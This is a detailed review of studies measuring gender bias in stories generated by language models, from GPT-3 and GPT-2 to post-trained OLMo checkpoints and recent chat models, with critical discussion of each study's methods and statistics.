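All six differences run in the familiar directions and are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. The largest, 0.018, amounts to 18 of every 1,000 words that the program sorted into topics, which a reader of a single story would not notice. The gaps may matter more relative to the size of a topic. If family took up an average share of 20 words per 1,000 in stories about men, it would take up 34 in stories about women. But the paper reports only the differences, so family could have been nearly twice as prominent for women or only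 slightly more so.

Some of the gap may also be circular, because the appearance topic includes the words "woman", "women" and "girl", and the first word of the war topic is "men". A story about a woman is likely to contain the word "woman", which raises its appearance score even if the story never describes her looks. Matching cannot remove this effect, because the matched stories still differ in the gender of their main character. This might be why matching barely reduced the appearance gap.

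Most of the other gaps did shrink. The gap for family fell from 0.014 to 0.007, the gap for machines also halved, and the gap for politics fell by more than half. An obvious explanation is confounding, because the original prompts differed in more than gender. Novelists put women in family scenes more often than they put men there, so more of the prompts about women begin with such scenes, and GPT-3 continues them. This part of the gap disappears when both stories start from the same sentence. If so, about half of the apparent family stereotype came from the human-written prompts and the rest from GPT-3.

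The true split could be different for several reasons. Matching holds the character's name constant along with the scene. If GPT-3 writes more about family because a character is called Mary, that is an effect of gender, but the matched comparison leaves it out. The matched set also contains only characters to whom GPT-3 gave both genders, which favours ambiguous or less familiar names like Douloti. Software errors can also narrow the gap. If the software attaches a stray "he" to a heroine, her story is counted as masculine. Such errors should be more common in the matched set, since a character with a clearly feminine name gets into it only through an error or an unusual choice by GPT-3. The matched figures are therefore better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

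Matching also doesn't establish that the gender came first. GPT-3 may write "she" and then turn to family, or it may start a scene about soldiers and then write "he". *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) found that a story's content can influence gender in newer models. Five models wrote about 148,000 simple children's stories, most of them with instructions to include particular traits. Without these instructions, about 72% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were masculine. Asking for a trait that psychologists class as stereotypically female, such as caring, lowered this share by about ten percentage points, and asking for a stereotypically male one raised it by about five. Lucy and Bamman's data support their conclusion that GPT-3 has linked certain contexts to gender, whichever comes first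 in a given story.

The topics that leaned towards women in the full set also tended to do so in the matched set, with a correlation of 0.91. A correlation this high is compatible with gaps that shrink by half, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the gaps. If every gap were exactly half as large, the correlation would be 1.

The researchers also tested how long GPT-3 stayed on a topic, using prompts that were already strongly about family or politics. On average, its stories stayed on family more when the main character was feminine, and on politics more when the main character was masculine.

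*Insidious by Design* (2026), a study of racial and gender patterns in generated stories, found something similar in newer models. Their stories about women centred on feelings and obligations to others, while their stories about men centred on plans, projects and careers. The study rated the writing in the stories about women as equally good or better, so quality ratings alone would not have revealed the difference.

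### Scores for appearance, intellect and power

Topics concern a whole story, including its minor characters and setting. To find out how GPT-3 described the main character, Lucy and Bamman collected the adjectives applied to that character and the verbs that had the character as their subject, such as "tremble" from "She trembled". They then scored how close each word was to appearance, intellect and power, using word vectors computed from the stories and the books.

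To score appearance, the researchers calculated each collected word's average similarity to 201 words related to beauty or sex. They scored intellect the same way, using 98 words. Simply counting the listed words would have missed related words and let a few very common ones dominate the scores.

Power needed another method, because opposites tend to have similar vectors. People use "strong" and "weak" in much the same kinds of sentences, so a word that is close to one is usually close to the other. The researchers therefore used a method that An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, had developed. They averaged the vectors of 113 words for strength and dominance, averaged those of 141 words for weakness, dependence, submission and fear, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result points from weakness towards strength. A word's power score measures how closely its own vector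 points in that direction:

power(x) = cos(x, average of strong words − average of weak words).

The cosine, written cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A toy example with two numbers per word shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose "strong" is (0.9, 0.4) and "weak" is (0.9, −0.4), where the first number represents everything the two words have in common and only the second distinguishes them. Suppose also that "commanded" is (0.7, 0.3) and "trembled" is (0.7, −0.3). The cosine with "strong" is 1.00 for "commanded" and still 0.68 for "trembled", so both verbs look fairly powerful. Subtracting "weak" from "strong" cancels the shared part and leaves (0, 0.8). The cosine with this difference is 0.39 for "commanded" and −0.39 for "trembled".

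In GPT-3's stories, feminine characters scored higher on appearance and lower on power than masculine ones, both across all the stories and in the matched ones. Contrary to the stereotype that women are less intelligent, feminine characters usually scored higher on intellect, though the difference was not statistically significant in the matched stories.

The result for power is the most trustworthy of these. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) tested both scoring methods on words that people had rated for pleasantness, excitement and dominance. Scores from the subtraction method, which was used for power, had correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the human ratings. The correlations were only 0.34 to 0.53 for plain similarity, the method used for appearance and intellect. The test did not include appearance or intellect, but it suggests that a small difference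 in either could be an artefact of the scoring.

The subtraction method has its own weakness, since its scores depend on which words define the two ends of the scale. An and colleagues built scales that run from negative to positive and checked how often a positive word scored above a negative one. It did so 92% of the time when the ends were "good" and "bad", but only 67% of the time when they were "happy" and "evil". Scales built from the most extreme words in two existing lists did no better than the average pair, and one of them did only slightly better than "happy" and "evil".

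The words for strength and weakness came from Fast and colleagues, who had paid crowd workers to sort the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives in Wattpad stories. The strong words include "smash" and "intimidating", so the scale may measure force versus fear more than authority. A quiet judge might therefore score lower than a gangster. The sexual half of the appearance list has a similar problem, because it came from a category that includes "kiss" and "flirt", which don't describe looks.

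The paper charts these scores without listing the values, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are. Later papers sometimes overstate them. According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, Lucy and Bamman showed that feminine characters "were primarily described by their appearance". They actually found that feminine characters had a higher average score for appearance, which can happen even if most of the words about a woman have nothing to do with her looks.

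### Powerful verbs did not close the gap

If GPT-3 writes weaker women by default, a user might try to correct this by describing a stronger one in the prompt. Lucy and Bamman looked for signs that this works. They selected prompts in which the character was the subject of a thinking verb, such as "interpret" or "critique", or of a high-power verb. The high-power verbs came from a list that Sap, Prasettio and colleagues (2017) compiled to study film characters in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*. New (2018) explains in *Measuring the Power and Agency of Movie Characters* that someone who "demands" something comes across as more powerful than someone who "implores".

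Characters scored higher on intellect when the prompt contained a thinking verb, but powerful verbs did not raise power scores in the same way. Even with a powerful verb in the prompt, feminine characters and those of unclear gender scored lower on power than masculine characters did across all prompts. The researchers suggest that gender differences in power may be hard to override without more targeted prompts.

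This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. The researchers selected sentences that already contained the right kind of verb, rather than swapping the verb in a fixed sentence, and such sentences differ in other ways. A sentence in which a character "critiques" something may well come from a novel about academics, and its other words would also push GPT-3 towards intellectual vocabulary. The powerful verbs may have failed because Sap's list concerns who has the upper hand over whom, while the power score compares words for strength with words for weakness and fear. A prompt could therefore show a character with the upper hand without affecting the score. A single verb at the start is also a weak influence on a story of 1,500 tokens.

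The result applies only to a base model, davinci. OpenAI withdrew that model on 4 January 2024, according to its *GPT-4 API general availability*, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

### Traits that a story only implies

Counting adjectives and verbs misses what a story implies. A sentence in which a man guides a woman into a parking space contains no insult, but it suggests that she can't park. Huang, Brahman and colleagues tried to measure such implications in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021). They trained GPT-2 further on ROCStories, a collection of about 98,000 very short everyday stories by people, and then had it write 9,796 stories, averaging 37 tokens, from titles not used in its training. The researchers treated the most frequently mentioned character as the protagonist and inferred that character's gender from the pronouns.

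The researchers then removed the characters' gender, so that "Tina made spaghetti for her boyfriend" became a sentence in which Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA. They ran each anonymous sentence through COMeT, a program that predicts what people would normally infer from an event. It suggested what the protagonist was like, felt and wanted, and how others would react. For the spaghetti sentence, it suggested that the protagonist was friendly and wanted to feed someone, and that the other person would be grateful. Finally, the researchers scored the suggested traits with much the same word lists that Lucy and Bamman had used.

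Traits suggested for male protagonists scored higher on intellect, and those for female protagonists scored higher on appearance. COMeT more often linked women's actions to motives concerning family, the body and sex, and men's actions to motives concerning money, power, leisure, risk and death. Protagonists' overall moods did not differ by gender, but female protagonists were more likely to make other characters feel good.

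Huang, Brahman and colleagues' result for intellect contradicts Lucy and Bamman's. The two studies used different models and stories, and they measured different things. Lucy and Bamman scored the words GPT-3 had written about a character, while Huang, Brahman and colleagues scored what another program inferred from the character's actions. GPT-2 might give men activities that seem to call for intelligence without using a word like "clever". Both studies also scored intellect by plain similarity, the weaker of the two methods, so neither result deserves much confidence.

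The researchers acknowledge that COMeT may add its own bias. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that a version of COMeT produced sweeping positive and negative generalizations about professions and other social groups. That version was trained on different data, and Huang's team hid the characters' gender. But COMeT could still have underrated the intelligence involved in cooking a meal, which would lower the scores of whichever gender cooks more.

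The researchers also trained a program to guess the protagonist's gender from COMeT's suggestions alone, and it was right 68% of the time. GPT-2 had written 3,619 stories with male protagonists and 2,078 with female ones, so if the test stories had the same mix, a program that always guessed "male" would have been right 64% of the time. The researchers took their result as a sign of substantial implicit bias. The suggestions did contain information about gender, but probably not much.

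### Inherited bias and added bias

Lucy and Bamman's comparison with books gives good evidence that GPT-3 repeats the biases of human writing, but less evidence about whether it exaggerates them. Topics that were associated more with women in the books also tended to be in GPT-3's stories, with a correlation of 0.84. As with the matched stories, the correlation doesn't measure the size of the gender differences. Part of the agreement also comes from the design, since each story and its comparison passage continue the same sentence, so a prompt about a soldier leads to war in both.

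Lucy and Bamman report that the gender differences in appearance and power were similar in GPT-3's stories and in the books. Both masculine and feminine characters had lower power scores in the stories, but the gap between them was about the same. This suggests that GPT-3 inherited these differences from human writing with little exaggeration. The result also fits Stuhler's (2024) finding, in *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)*, that authors wrote women as more passive than men throughout that period, and that male authors did so more than female authors.

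The books may not be a fully independent comparison, because davinci may have memorised some of the 402. *Speak, Memory* (2023) showed that later OpenAI models had memorised passages from many copyrighted novels, and bestsellers were among the most memorised. If davinci had memorised some of the books in the comparison, some of its stories may resemble them as a result, and GPT-3 would look more like human authors than it would if compared with books it had not memorised.

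The GPT-2 study also examined human stories with the same titles. Among protagonists whose gender the researchers could determine, 42% were female in the human stories and 36% in GPT-2's, so the model increased the surplus of men, although it had learned from similar stories. Some of this increase probably came from the sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes the more likely options even more likely. If the model had chosen each protagonist's gender in a single draw, with the odds found in the human stories, this setting alone would have lowered the female share from 42% to about 39%, roughly half of the change. GPT-2's stories also linked gender to anxiety, risk and death, while the human stories did not. The model therefore seems to have added some bias, though part of it may have come from the sampling.

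Three years later, Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz made a larger comparison. They collected 97,000 story ideas from a Reddit forum, along with the stories users had written in response, and had the chat model GPT-3.5 write stories from the same ideas. They used COMeT to infer the protagonists' traits and scored those traits by methods close to Lucy and Bamman's. The table shows the gaps between male and female protagonists, calculated from their averages, in standard deviations.

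| Score | Who scores higher | Gap in human stories | Gap in GPT-3.5's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Women | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Power | Men | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Intellect | Men | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The gaps run in the same direction in stories by people and by GPT-3.5, a similarity the researchers emphasise, but GPT-3.5's are wider on all three scores and about twice as wide for power. All of the gaps are small by the usual standards of psychology, where 0.2 counts as a small effect. Unlike Lucy and Bamman, the researchers did not pair stories about women with stories about men from the same prompt, so some of each gap may reflect the situations in the prompts.

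GPT-3's characters had been less powerful than those in published books. GPT-3.5 made nearly all its characters, especially men, more powerful than Reddit's amateur writers made theirs. Its female protagonists scored 0.24 for power, well above even the men in the Reddit stories, who scored −0.38. They were also more powerful than Reddit's female protagonists, but further behind the men in their own stories than Reddit's women were.

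## Stories about workers by chat models, and what each training stage changes

Men outnumbered women in stories by GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were base models. Chat models are base models that have been trained further to act as assistants, a step called post-training. In their stories about workers, the worker is usually a woman. Several teams have found this reversal independently, but its cause is less certain. Most of the teams suspect post-training, though few could check because the companies behind the best-known models don't publish their training data.

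### Women doctors and male carpenters

An early study, Spillner's *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (2024), examined 2,102 stories by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Spillner asked the model for "a day in the life" of people in 66 occupations without mentioning gender. The stories were simple and introduced a single named character at the start, so she inferred the character's gender from whichever of "she", "he" and "they" appeared most often. This method was right in all 90 stories she checked by hand.

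Spillner chose the occupations using ratings that Kennison and Trofe published in 2003, in which people judged how likely a worker in each job was to be a woman or a man. Half of her occupations leaned female and half male, so a model that repeated these stereotypes, or exaggerated them equally in both directions, would have written about as many women as men. In a balanced set of 27 stories per occupation, 1,171 of GPT-3.5's main characters (66%) were women, 609 were men, and two were non-binary or had no stated gender.

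In all but five of the occupations that people rated as female, every main character was a woman. Among the occupations rated as male, butchers, bartenders, carpenters and computer programmers stayed mostly male, more so than the ratings would suggest. Pilots, chefs, bankers and professors were split fairly evenly. Lawyers, dentists, research scientists and astronauts were at least 80% female, and doctors were 97% female, or all but one of about 30 stories. Spillner points out that most of the male-rated jobs that became female in the stories are prestigious, while most of those that stayed male are manual or less respected. Tattooists, who became female, and programmers, who stayed male, are exceptions. No occupation rated as female became mostly male in the stories.

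She suggests that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during training knew the common complaint about male doctors and female nurses, and overcorrected the part about doctors. She also considers that GPT-3.5 may have learned from short stories published online in which women often have the lead. She could not test either explanation because the model is closed.

### Ten models and two yardsticks

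Later chat models from other companies do the same. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2, by asking for the opening of a story and the full name of its main character. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations. Software inferred the characters' gender from their names and agreed with human labels on 98.8% of 3,000 stories.

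Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the occupations, while men did so in only five. Averaged over occupations, men's share of the characters was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share of the American labour market, depending on the model. It was even further below the share that people's stereotypes would predict, again using the ratings by Kennison and Trofe.

The order of the occupations changed much less. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation. For GPT-4o mini, tau was 0.67 with the stereotype ratings and 0.59 with the labour statistics, which means agreement on about 84% and 80% of pairs, ignoring ties. For all ten models, tau was higher with the stereotype ratings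 than with the labour statistics, by between 0.03 and 0.12.

The agreement among all ten models is limited evidence, because all were compared with the same two rankings and a flaw in either affects every comparison. The labour statistics have such a flaw, because they sometimes combine occupations that people rated separately, such as "writers and authors". This blurs the real ranking and lowers its agreement with any model. The study shows that the models kept a familiar ranking of occupations while raising the share of women in nearly all of them. It is harder to say whether they took that ranking from stereotypes or from the facts behind them, since the two rankings are alike.

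The size of the surplus depends on the request. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) also found more women than men in every model's stories about 25 occupations, but the overall difference was only about 2%. When Masoudian and colleagues asked GPT-4o for simple children's stories, most of the gendered words were masculine. Chat models evidently don't produce more female characters in every kind of story.

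### What the women and the men are like

*More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models pick a gender at random for each worker and otherwise write the same text. If they did, a surplus of women would be fairly harmless. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 write short personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, using prompts that again did not mention gender, and assigned a gender to each text from its pronouns and titles.

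On average, the models wrote about more women than men, and the share of women was higher than in the American workforce. The two newer models wrote about an even higher share of women than GPT-3.5 did. As in Spillner's stories, manual jobs were the exception, and the share of women among plumbers, carpenters, janitors and technicians hardly changed. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 wrote about no non-binary people, and GPT-4o-mini wrote about none in 35 of the 63 occupations.

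These shares are less precise than the reported standard errors imply. The paper lists standard errors below 0.3 percentage points, but with 200 texts per occupation, the standard error for an evenly split job is about 3.5 points. The published values look as though someone divided the standard deviation by the number of texts instead of by its square root. The general surplus of women is far too large for this to matter, but a difference of a few points between two models in one occupation could easily be due to chance.

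To compare the descriptions, the researchers generated texts until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each occupation and prompt. This was practical only where each gender made up at least 10% of the texts, which left fewer than 36 occupations. For each of these, they listed the marked words, which occur significantly more often in texts about one gender than in texts about the other. They then did the same with prompts that stated a gender, such as a persona of an engineer "who is a woman". This gave them four lists per occupation, one for each gender when the model chose it and one for each when the prompt stated it.

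They then checked whether the model's own women resemble the women it writes on request. The distance from one list, C, to another, T, is

CH(C, T) = average, over the words in C, of the distance to the nearest word in T,

where the distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of their vectors. The score of a list is its distance to the words for requested women minus its distance to the words for requested men:

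score(C) = CH(C, requested women) − CH(C, requested men).

For example, the model's own female engineers might have just two marked words, "empathy" and "mentor". If the nearest words for requested women are at distances of 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.25. If the nearest words for requested men are at 0.5 and 0.7, the average is 0.60. The score is then 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35, which is negative because the list is closer to the words for requested women.

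In every occupation and model that the researchers could test, when the model itself chose to write about a woman, its words were closer to those it used when asked for a woman, and when it chose a man, they were closer to those it used when asked for a man. This fits the way a language model writes, because once it has written "she", it continues from that word much as if the user had asked for a woman. The result shows that stereotyped descriptions can appear even when the user doesn't draw attention to gender.

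The score is a poor measure of how large the differences are, because the lists contain only words that differ in the first place. The researchers removed pronouns before computing it, but apparently not other gendered words. Their lists for software engineers include "woman", "girls" and "Alice" on the female side, which would push the score in the expected direction even without any stereotype.

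A more striking figure in the paper has a similar weakness. The researchers sorted the marked words into 1,500 groups of related words and found that 1,346 were at least 50% more common for one gender. But the groups included only words that had already differed by gender in at least one occupation, so it is unsurprising that most groups leaned toward one gender.

The words themselves are better evidence. Across models and many occupations, texts about women used more words related to empathy, passion, yoga, awards, inspiration, diversity and advocacy, while texts about men used more words related to sports. In GPT-4o-mini's texts, "empowered" was more typical of female engineers, and "startup" and "technical" of male ones. The word lists for its software engineers, which combine texts with and without a requested gender, include "barriers", "mentorship" and "imposter" for women, and "code",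 "gaming" and "github" for men. The text about men is about the engineering, but much of the text about women is about being a woman in the field.

Most of the words the models use for women are compliments. Mickel and colleagues argue that these compliments still do harm, because stories of inspiring women credit success to individual effort and hide the obstacles, and because talk of diversity makes women responsible for fixing the workplace. They support this with work from sociology, but they did not show the texts to readers, so it remains an interpretation. Their finding that the gap in descriptions widened from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini is also tentative, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04.

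### How post-training could add women

Mickel and colleagues suspect that companies trained their models to write more women, but say they cannot confirm it because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o-mini. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* raises the same suspicion and offers one piece of evidence. When GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, was given the same prompts, 82% of its main characters were men. GPT-2 XL had no post-training. Its result differs sharply from GPT-4o's, but the two models also differ in size, age and training text, any of which could explain the gap.

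A better test compares one model with itself before and after each stage of post-training. This requires a developer who publishes the intermediate versions, known as checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, along with the training data. The post-training of OLMo 3 has three stages:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers to example requests.
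- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it sees pairs of answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred answer more probable and the other one less so.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it attempts tasks whose solutions a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones.

SFT could add women to the stories if the example answers contain many of them, and DPO could if the preferred answers contain more women than the rejected ones. It is harder to see why a reward for correct solutions would affect a fictional carpenter's gender.

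### OLMo 3 at four stages

Gadhia and colleagues had the base model and the three later checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 write 19,200 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts also said whether the worker had attended university, and the researchers sampled at four temperatures. The prompt stated the worker's gender for half of the narratives and left the model to choose it for the rest. Many narratives were in the first person and contained no "he" or "she", so the researchers had another language model judge the gender. Its judgments matched the prompt in 90.5% of the narratives where the prompt had stated the gender.

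They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a woman are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man, so a share of 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. The last column of the table gives an example for an occupation in which the base model writes equal numbers of women and men.

| Checkpoint | Odds ratio against the base model | 95% confidence interval | Women, if the base model writes 50% |
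|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Where women make up 10% of the base model's characters, an odds ratio of 3.14 raises their share to 26%, which is less than triple.

The occupation mattered far more than the training stage. The odds that a worker was a woman were 7.4 times as high for nurses as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. If half the artists were women, 88% of the nurses and 0.6% of the carpenters would be. Multiplying all the odds by 3.14 would raise these figures to 96% and 1.8%, so almost all the carpenters would still be men.

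This calculation assumes, as the researchers' statistical model does, that training changes the odds by the same factor in every occupation, so it couldn't have revealed a change in the ranking of occupations. But their separate results for each occupation support the general picture. The checkpoints' stories had a higher share of women than the American workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and those jobs had the fewest women throughout.

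A university education doubled the odds that the worker was a woman (odds ratio 2.03). This may be related to the pattern in Spillner's stories, where women moved into medicine, law and science but not the building trades, though here the effect appeared even between workers in the same occupation. Lower sampling temperatures also produced more women, as expected when a woman is already the more likely choice.

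### Did post-training cause the increase?

Gadhia and colleagues write that each successive stage raises the odds that the worker is a woman. All three checkpoints are clearly above the base model, but the only clear increase from one stage to the next is from the base model to SFT. The confidence intervals of the three checkpoints overlap almost completely, so the later increases, from 2.31 to 2.77 and from 2.77 to 3.14, could be chance.

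The prompt also changed at that point. The base model needed a text to continue, so the researchers gave it a first-person one that began "I am thinking of someone who is a" and ended with the start of the narrative, such as "The carpenter is". The later checkpoints got a direct instruction to write the narrative. The different wording alone could have affected the characters' gender. For instance, a model continuing from "The carpenter is" doesn't need to name the character right away, and a model that starts with a name may choose a different gender from one that starts with a job. The one large difference is therefore confounded by the change of prompt, and the differences between checkpoints that shared a prompt are small and uncertain.

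The researchers also tried 84 occupations before choosing their 15, and in nearly all of them the base model wrote a larger share of women than the labour market has. Post-training therefore didn't create this surplus, though it may have enlarged it.

The prompt may be one reason for the early surplus. In the narratives where the model chose the gender, the prompt asked it to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". Few people would ask for a story about a mechanic that way, and mentioning gender and ethnicity may make a model's output more like texts about diversity. All four checkpoints were given this phrase, so it would affect the level of the surplus more than the change between stages.

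Another possible reason is that the base model had already been trained on some text of the kind used to train assistants. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its developers' technical report, the last part of the base training used 100 billion tokens of selected text. About 6% of it consisted of requests with answers, including data that the institute had previously used to fine-tune assistants. If the tendency to write female characters comes from such text, the base model would already have some of it, and the comparison with later checkpoints would understate the effect of assistant training. Testing this would require training the base model again without this material, which none of these studies did.

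The researchers also looked for the cause in the fine-tuning data, which contained about 2.1 million exchanges. Feminine words such as "she", "mother" and "Mrs" occurred 2.41 million times, 7.7% more often than masculine ones, which occurred 2.24 million times. A model that copied this ratio would make about 52% of its characters women, far too few to explain an odds ratio of 2.31. Where the data mentioned specific occupations, the workers were mostly men, so copying those examples should have lowered the share of women.

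This is good evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the model reproduces the word counts of its fine-tuning data, but it doesn't rule out other versions. Most exchanges in such a collection don't ask for a story, and the few that do could teach a model what an invented character is usually called while hardly changing the total counts. The search for occupations is also limited because the researchers classified the user's half of each exchange, while fine-tuning normally teaches a model to write the assistant's half.

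### From the training text to an older OLMo

Thaler and colleagues had earlier followed the first generation of OLMo from its training text, which leaned towards men, through two stages of post-training. The table shows how much the share of women in each version's output differed from the share in the training text, averaged over 220 occupations.

| Version of OLMo 7B | Difference from the training text |
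|---|---|
| Base model | −8.5 points |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | +10.5 points |
| After training on preferences as well | +27.1 points |

As in the OLMo 3 study, the change from the first row to the second could be due to different prompts. The base model continued statements such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the later versions answered requests to describe a plumber. But both later versions answered the same requests, so the wording can't account for the increase of almost 17 points between them. This is the best evidence so far that post-training can increase the share of women.

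The preference data offers a plausible explanation for the increase in women. Preference training moves a model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones. Both sets contained more masculine words than feminine ones, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones, so the training would also move the model towards writing about women, even if nobody intended it. Spillner's idea that human raters corrected stereotypes about doctors can't be the whole explanation, at least for this model, because the developers took the preferences in this collection from another AI system. Thaler and colleagues didn't train a version on balanced pairs to check whether the increase would disappear.

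The increase in women was again mainly in the professions. After both stages, their share was 52 points above the training text in the sciences, 51 in architecture and engineering and 47 in computing, but only 10 in construction and 7 in repair work. Spillner found much the same division in models from other developers, as did Mickel and colleagues, so it is one of the more dependable results in this literature. It also counts against the theory that developers simply raised the number of women, because a general increase would have brought many more women into trades such as plumbing. The pattern would be better explained if the models had learned it from texts that celebrate women in science and engineering, but no study has tested this.

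The preference stage had a large effect in the older OLMo model, but in OLMo 3 its effect was too small to distinguish from none. The two models used different preference data. OLMo 3 may also have had less room to improve, since a model that already writes mostly female characters has fewer male characters to replace.

Results for reward models also suggest no general rule. A reward model is a program that scores answers during training in place of a human judge, and many developers have used one to teach their assistants what people prefer. If people's preferences consistently favoured women, reward models should have learned to favour them too. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared how 16 of them scored sentences about workers that differed only in gender. Six leaned towards men, four leaned towards women and six had no detectable lean, and the researchers concluded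 that the direction is mostly an accident of the individual training run. On another test, 12 of the 16 scored stereotyped sentences higher, and none did the reverse. The tests used single sentences and publicly available reward models, so the results may not hold for stories or for the private models that large companies use. Still, they make it seem unlikely that human preferences push every chat model towards female characters, and the agreement between models from different companies remains unexplained.

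### Variety in stories about women and men

In the other half of their experiment, Gadhia and colleagues stated the worker's gender and measured how much the stories differed from one another. They converted each story into a vector that represents its content, then took the average distance between the ten stories written from the same prompt. A low value means the model wrote much the same story each time.

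The base model's stories about women were slightly more varied than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations, but post-training reversed the difference. The first two columns below show the change in variety from the base model, and the last shows the resulting gap between the genders, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Checkpoint | Stories about men | Stories about women | Women minus men |
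|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | +0.23 |
| After SFT | +0.99 | +0.27 | −0.50 |
| After DPO | +0.69 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.44 |
| After RLVR | +0.84 | +0.13 (not significant) | −0.49 |

Stories about men were more varied at every later stage than in the base model, although most of the increase came with SFT and some of it was later lost. Stories about women became slightly more varied at first, then returned to roughly the base model's level. The change of prompt after the base model is less of a problem here because it applied equally to women and men. It could produce the gap only if the new wording affected stories about women differently from stories about men.

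Post-trained checkpoints also wrote gloomier stories than the base model, but the change was smaller for women. After RLVR, the sentiment score had fallen by 1.63 standard deviations in stories about men and by 1.23 in stories about women. Greater warmth and less variety in stories about women would fit the pattern that Mickel and colleagues describe, in which women receive a standard set of compliments, but the measure of variety doesn't show whether the stories share such compliments.

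The gap in variety disappeared when the prompt left the gender open, so the loss of variety affects people who ask for a woman but not those who get one without asking. By the final checkpoint, stories in which OLMo 3 had chosen a woman had gained 0.35 standard deviations, and those in which it had chosen a man had gained 0.30. The difference between the two halves of the experiment is far too large to be chance. Mickel and colleagues found different words for women and men even without a stated gender, which is compatible with this result because two sets of stories can be equally varied and still use different vocabulary. Perhaps a request for a female mechanic leads the model to write about being a woman in a garage, which allows fewer plots than writing about a garage in general.

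## Animal stories in which female characters almost disappear

Chat models write mostly female characters in stories about workers, but almost none in stories about talking animals. Finkley, Li and Walsh reported this in *Neutrality Bites*, presented in June 2026. The models they studied often didn't specify the animal's gender, and when they did, they nearly always wrote "he".

Talking animals make a useful test because a word like "bear" doesn't specify a gender and human authors strongly tend to make such characters male.

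### The male default in children's books

*Sixty years of gender representation in children's books* (Casey, Novick and Lourenco, 2021) examined 3,280 books with a single male or female lead, published between 1960 and 2020. In fiction, human leads were about evenly split. Among animals and other non-human leads, there were 3.09 males for every female. Female authors wrote more female than male human leads, but more than twice as many male as female non-human leads.

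Walsh had earlier worked with Samora, Pera-McGhee and Diehm (2025) on *Bears Will Be Boys*, a survey of about 300 popular picture books for the online magazine The Pudding. About 66% of the animal characters were "he", 31% were "she" and 2% were "it". Of the animals that appeared in at least ten books, only birds, ducks and cats were female more often than male.

Sociologists who studied nearly 6,000 American children's books from the twentieth century also found more gender inequality among animal characters than among human ones. According to Florida State University's *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George* (2011), they suspected that publishers had used animals to avoid the question of gender. If so, this didn't work, because most of the animals had a gender anyway.

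Parents reading aloud may add to the imbalance. DeLoache, Cassidy and Carpenter (1987), in *The Three Bears Are All Boys*, recorded ten mothers looking at picture books with their small children. The mothers gave a gender to 49 animals whose pictures didn't show one, and made 46 of them male. One exception was "Mrs. Duck", a large duck with two small ones. Some mothers may have meant "he" neutrally, as was common then, but the researchers cite evidence that children understand the word as male.

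### Seven animals in four places

Finkley and her colleagues gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the opening "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving" and asked for up to three sentences. In other versions, they replaced the bear with a bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the river with a farm, kitchen or store. Each model wrote 50 stories for every combination of animal and place at each of two or three temperature settings, for a total of 23,800.

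Coreference software then found the pronouns that referred to the animal. The researchers classed "he" as masculine, "she" as feminine, and "it" and "they" as neutral. Stories that only repeated the noun, as in "the pig", formed a fourth class, which the table combines with the neutral one. The table's last column, calculated from the paper's figures, leaves out stories in which the animal has no gender.

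| Stories by | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Females among gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
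| All six, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

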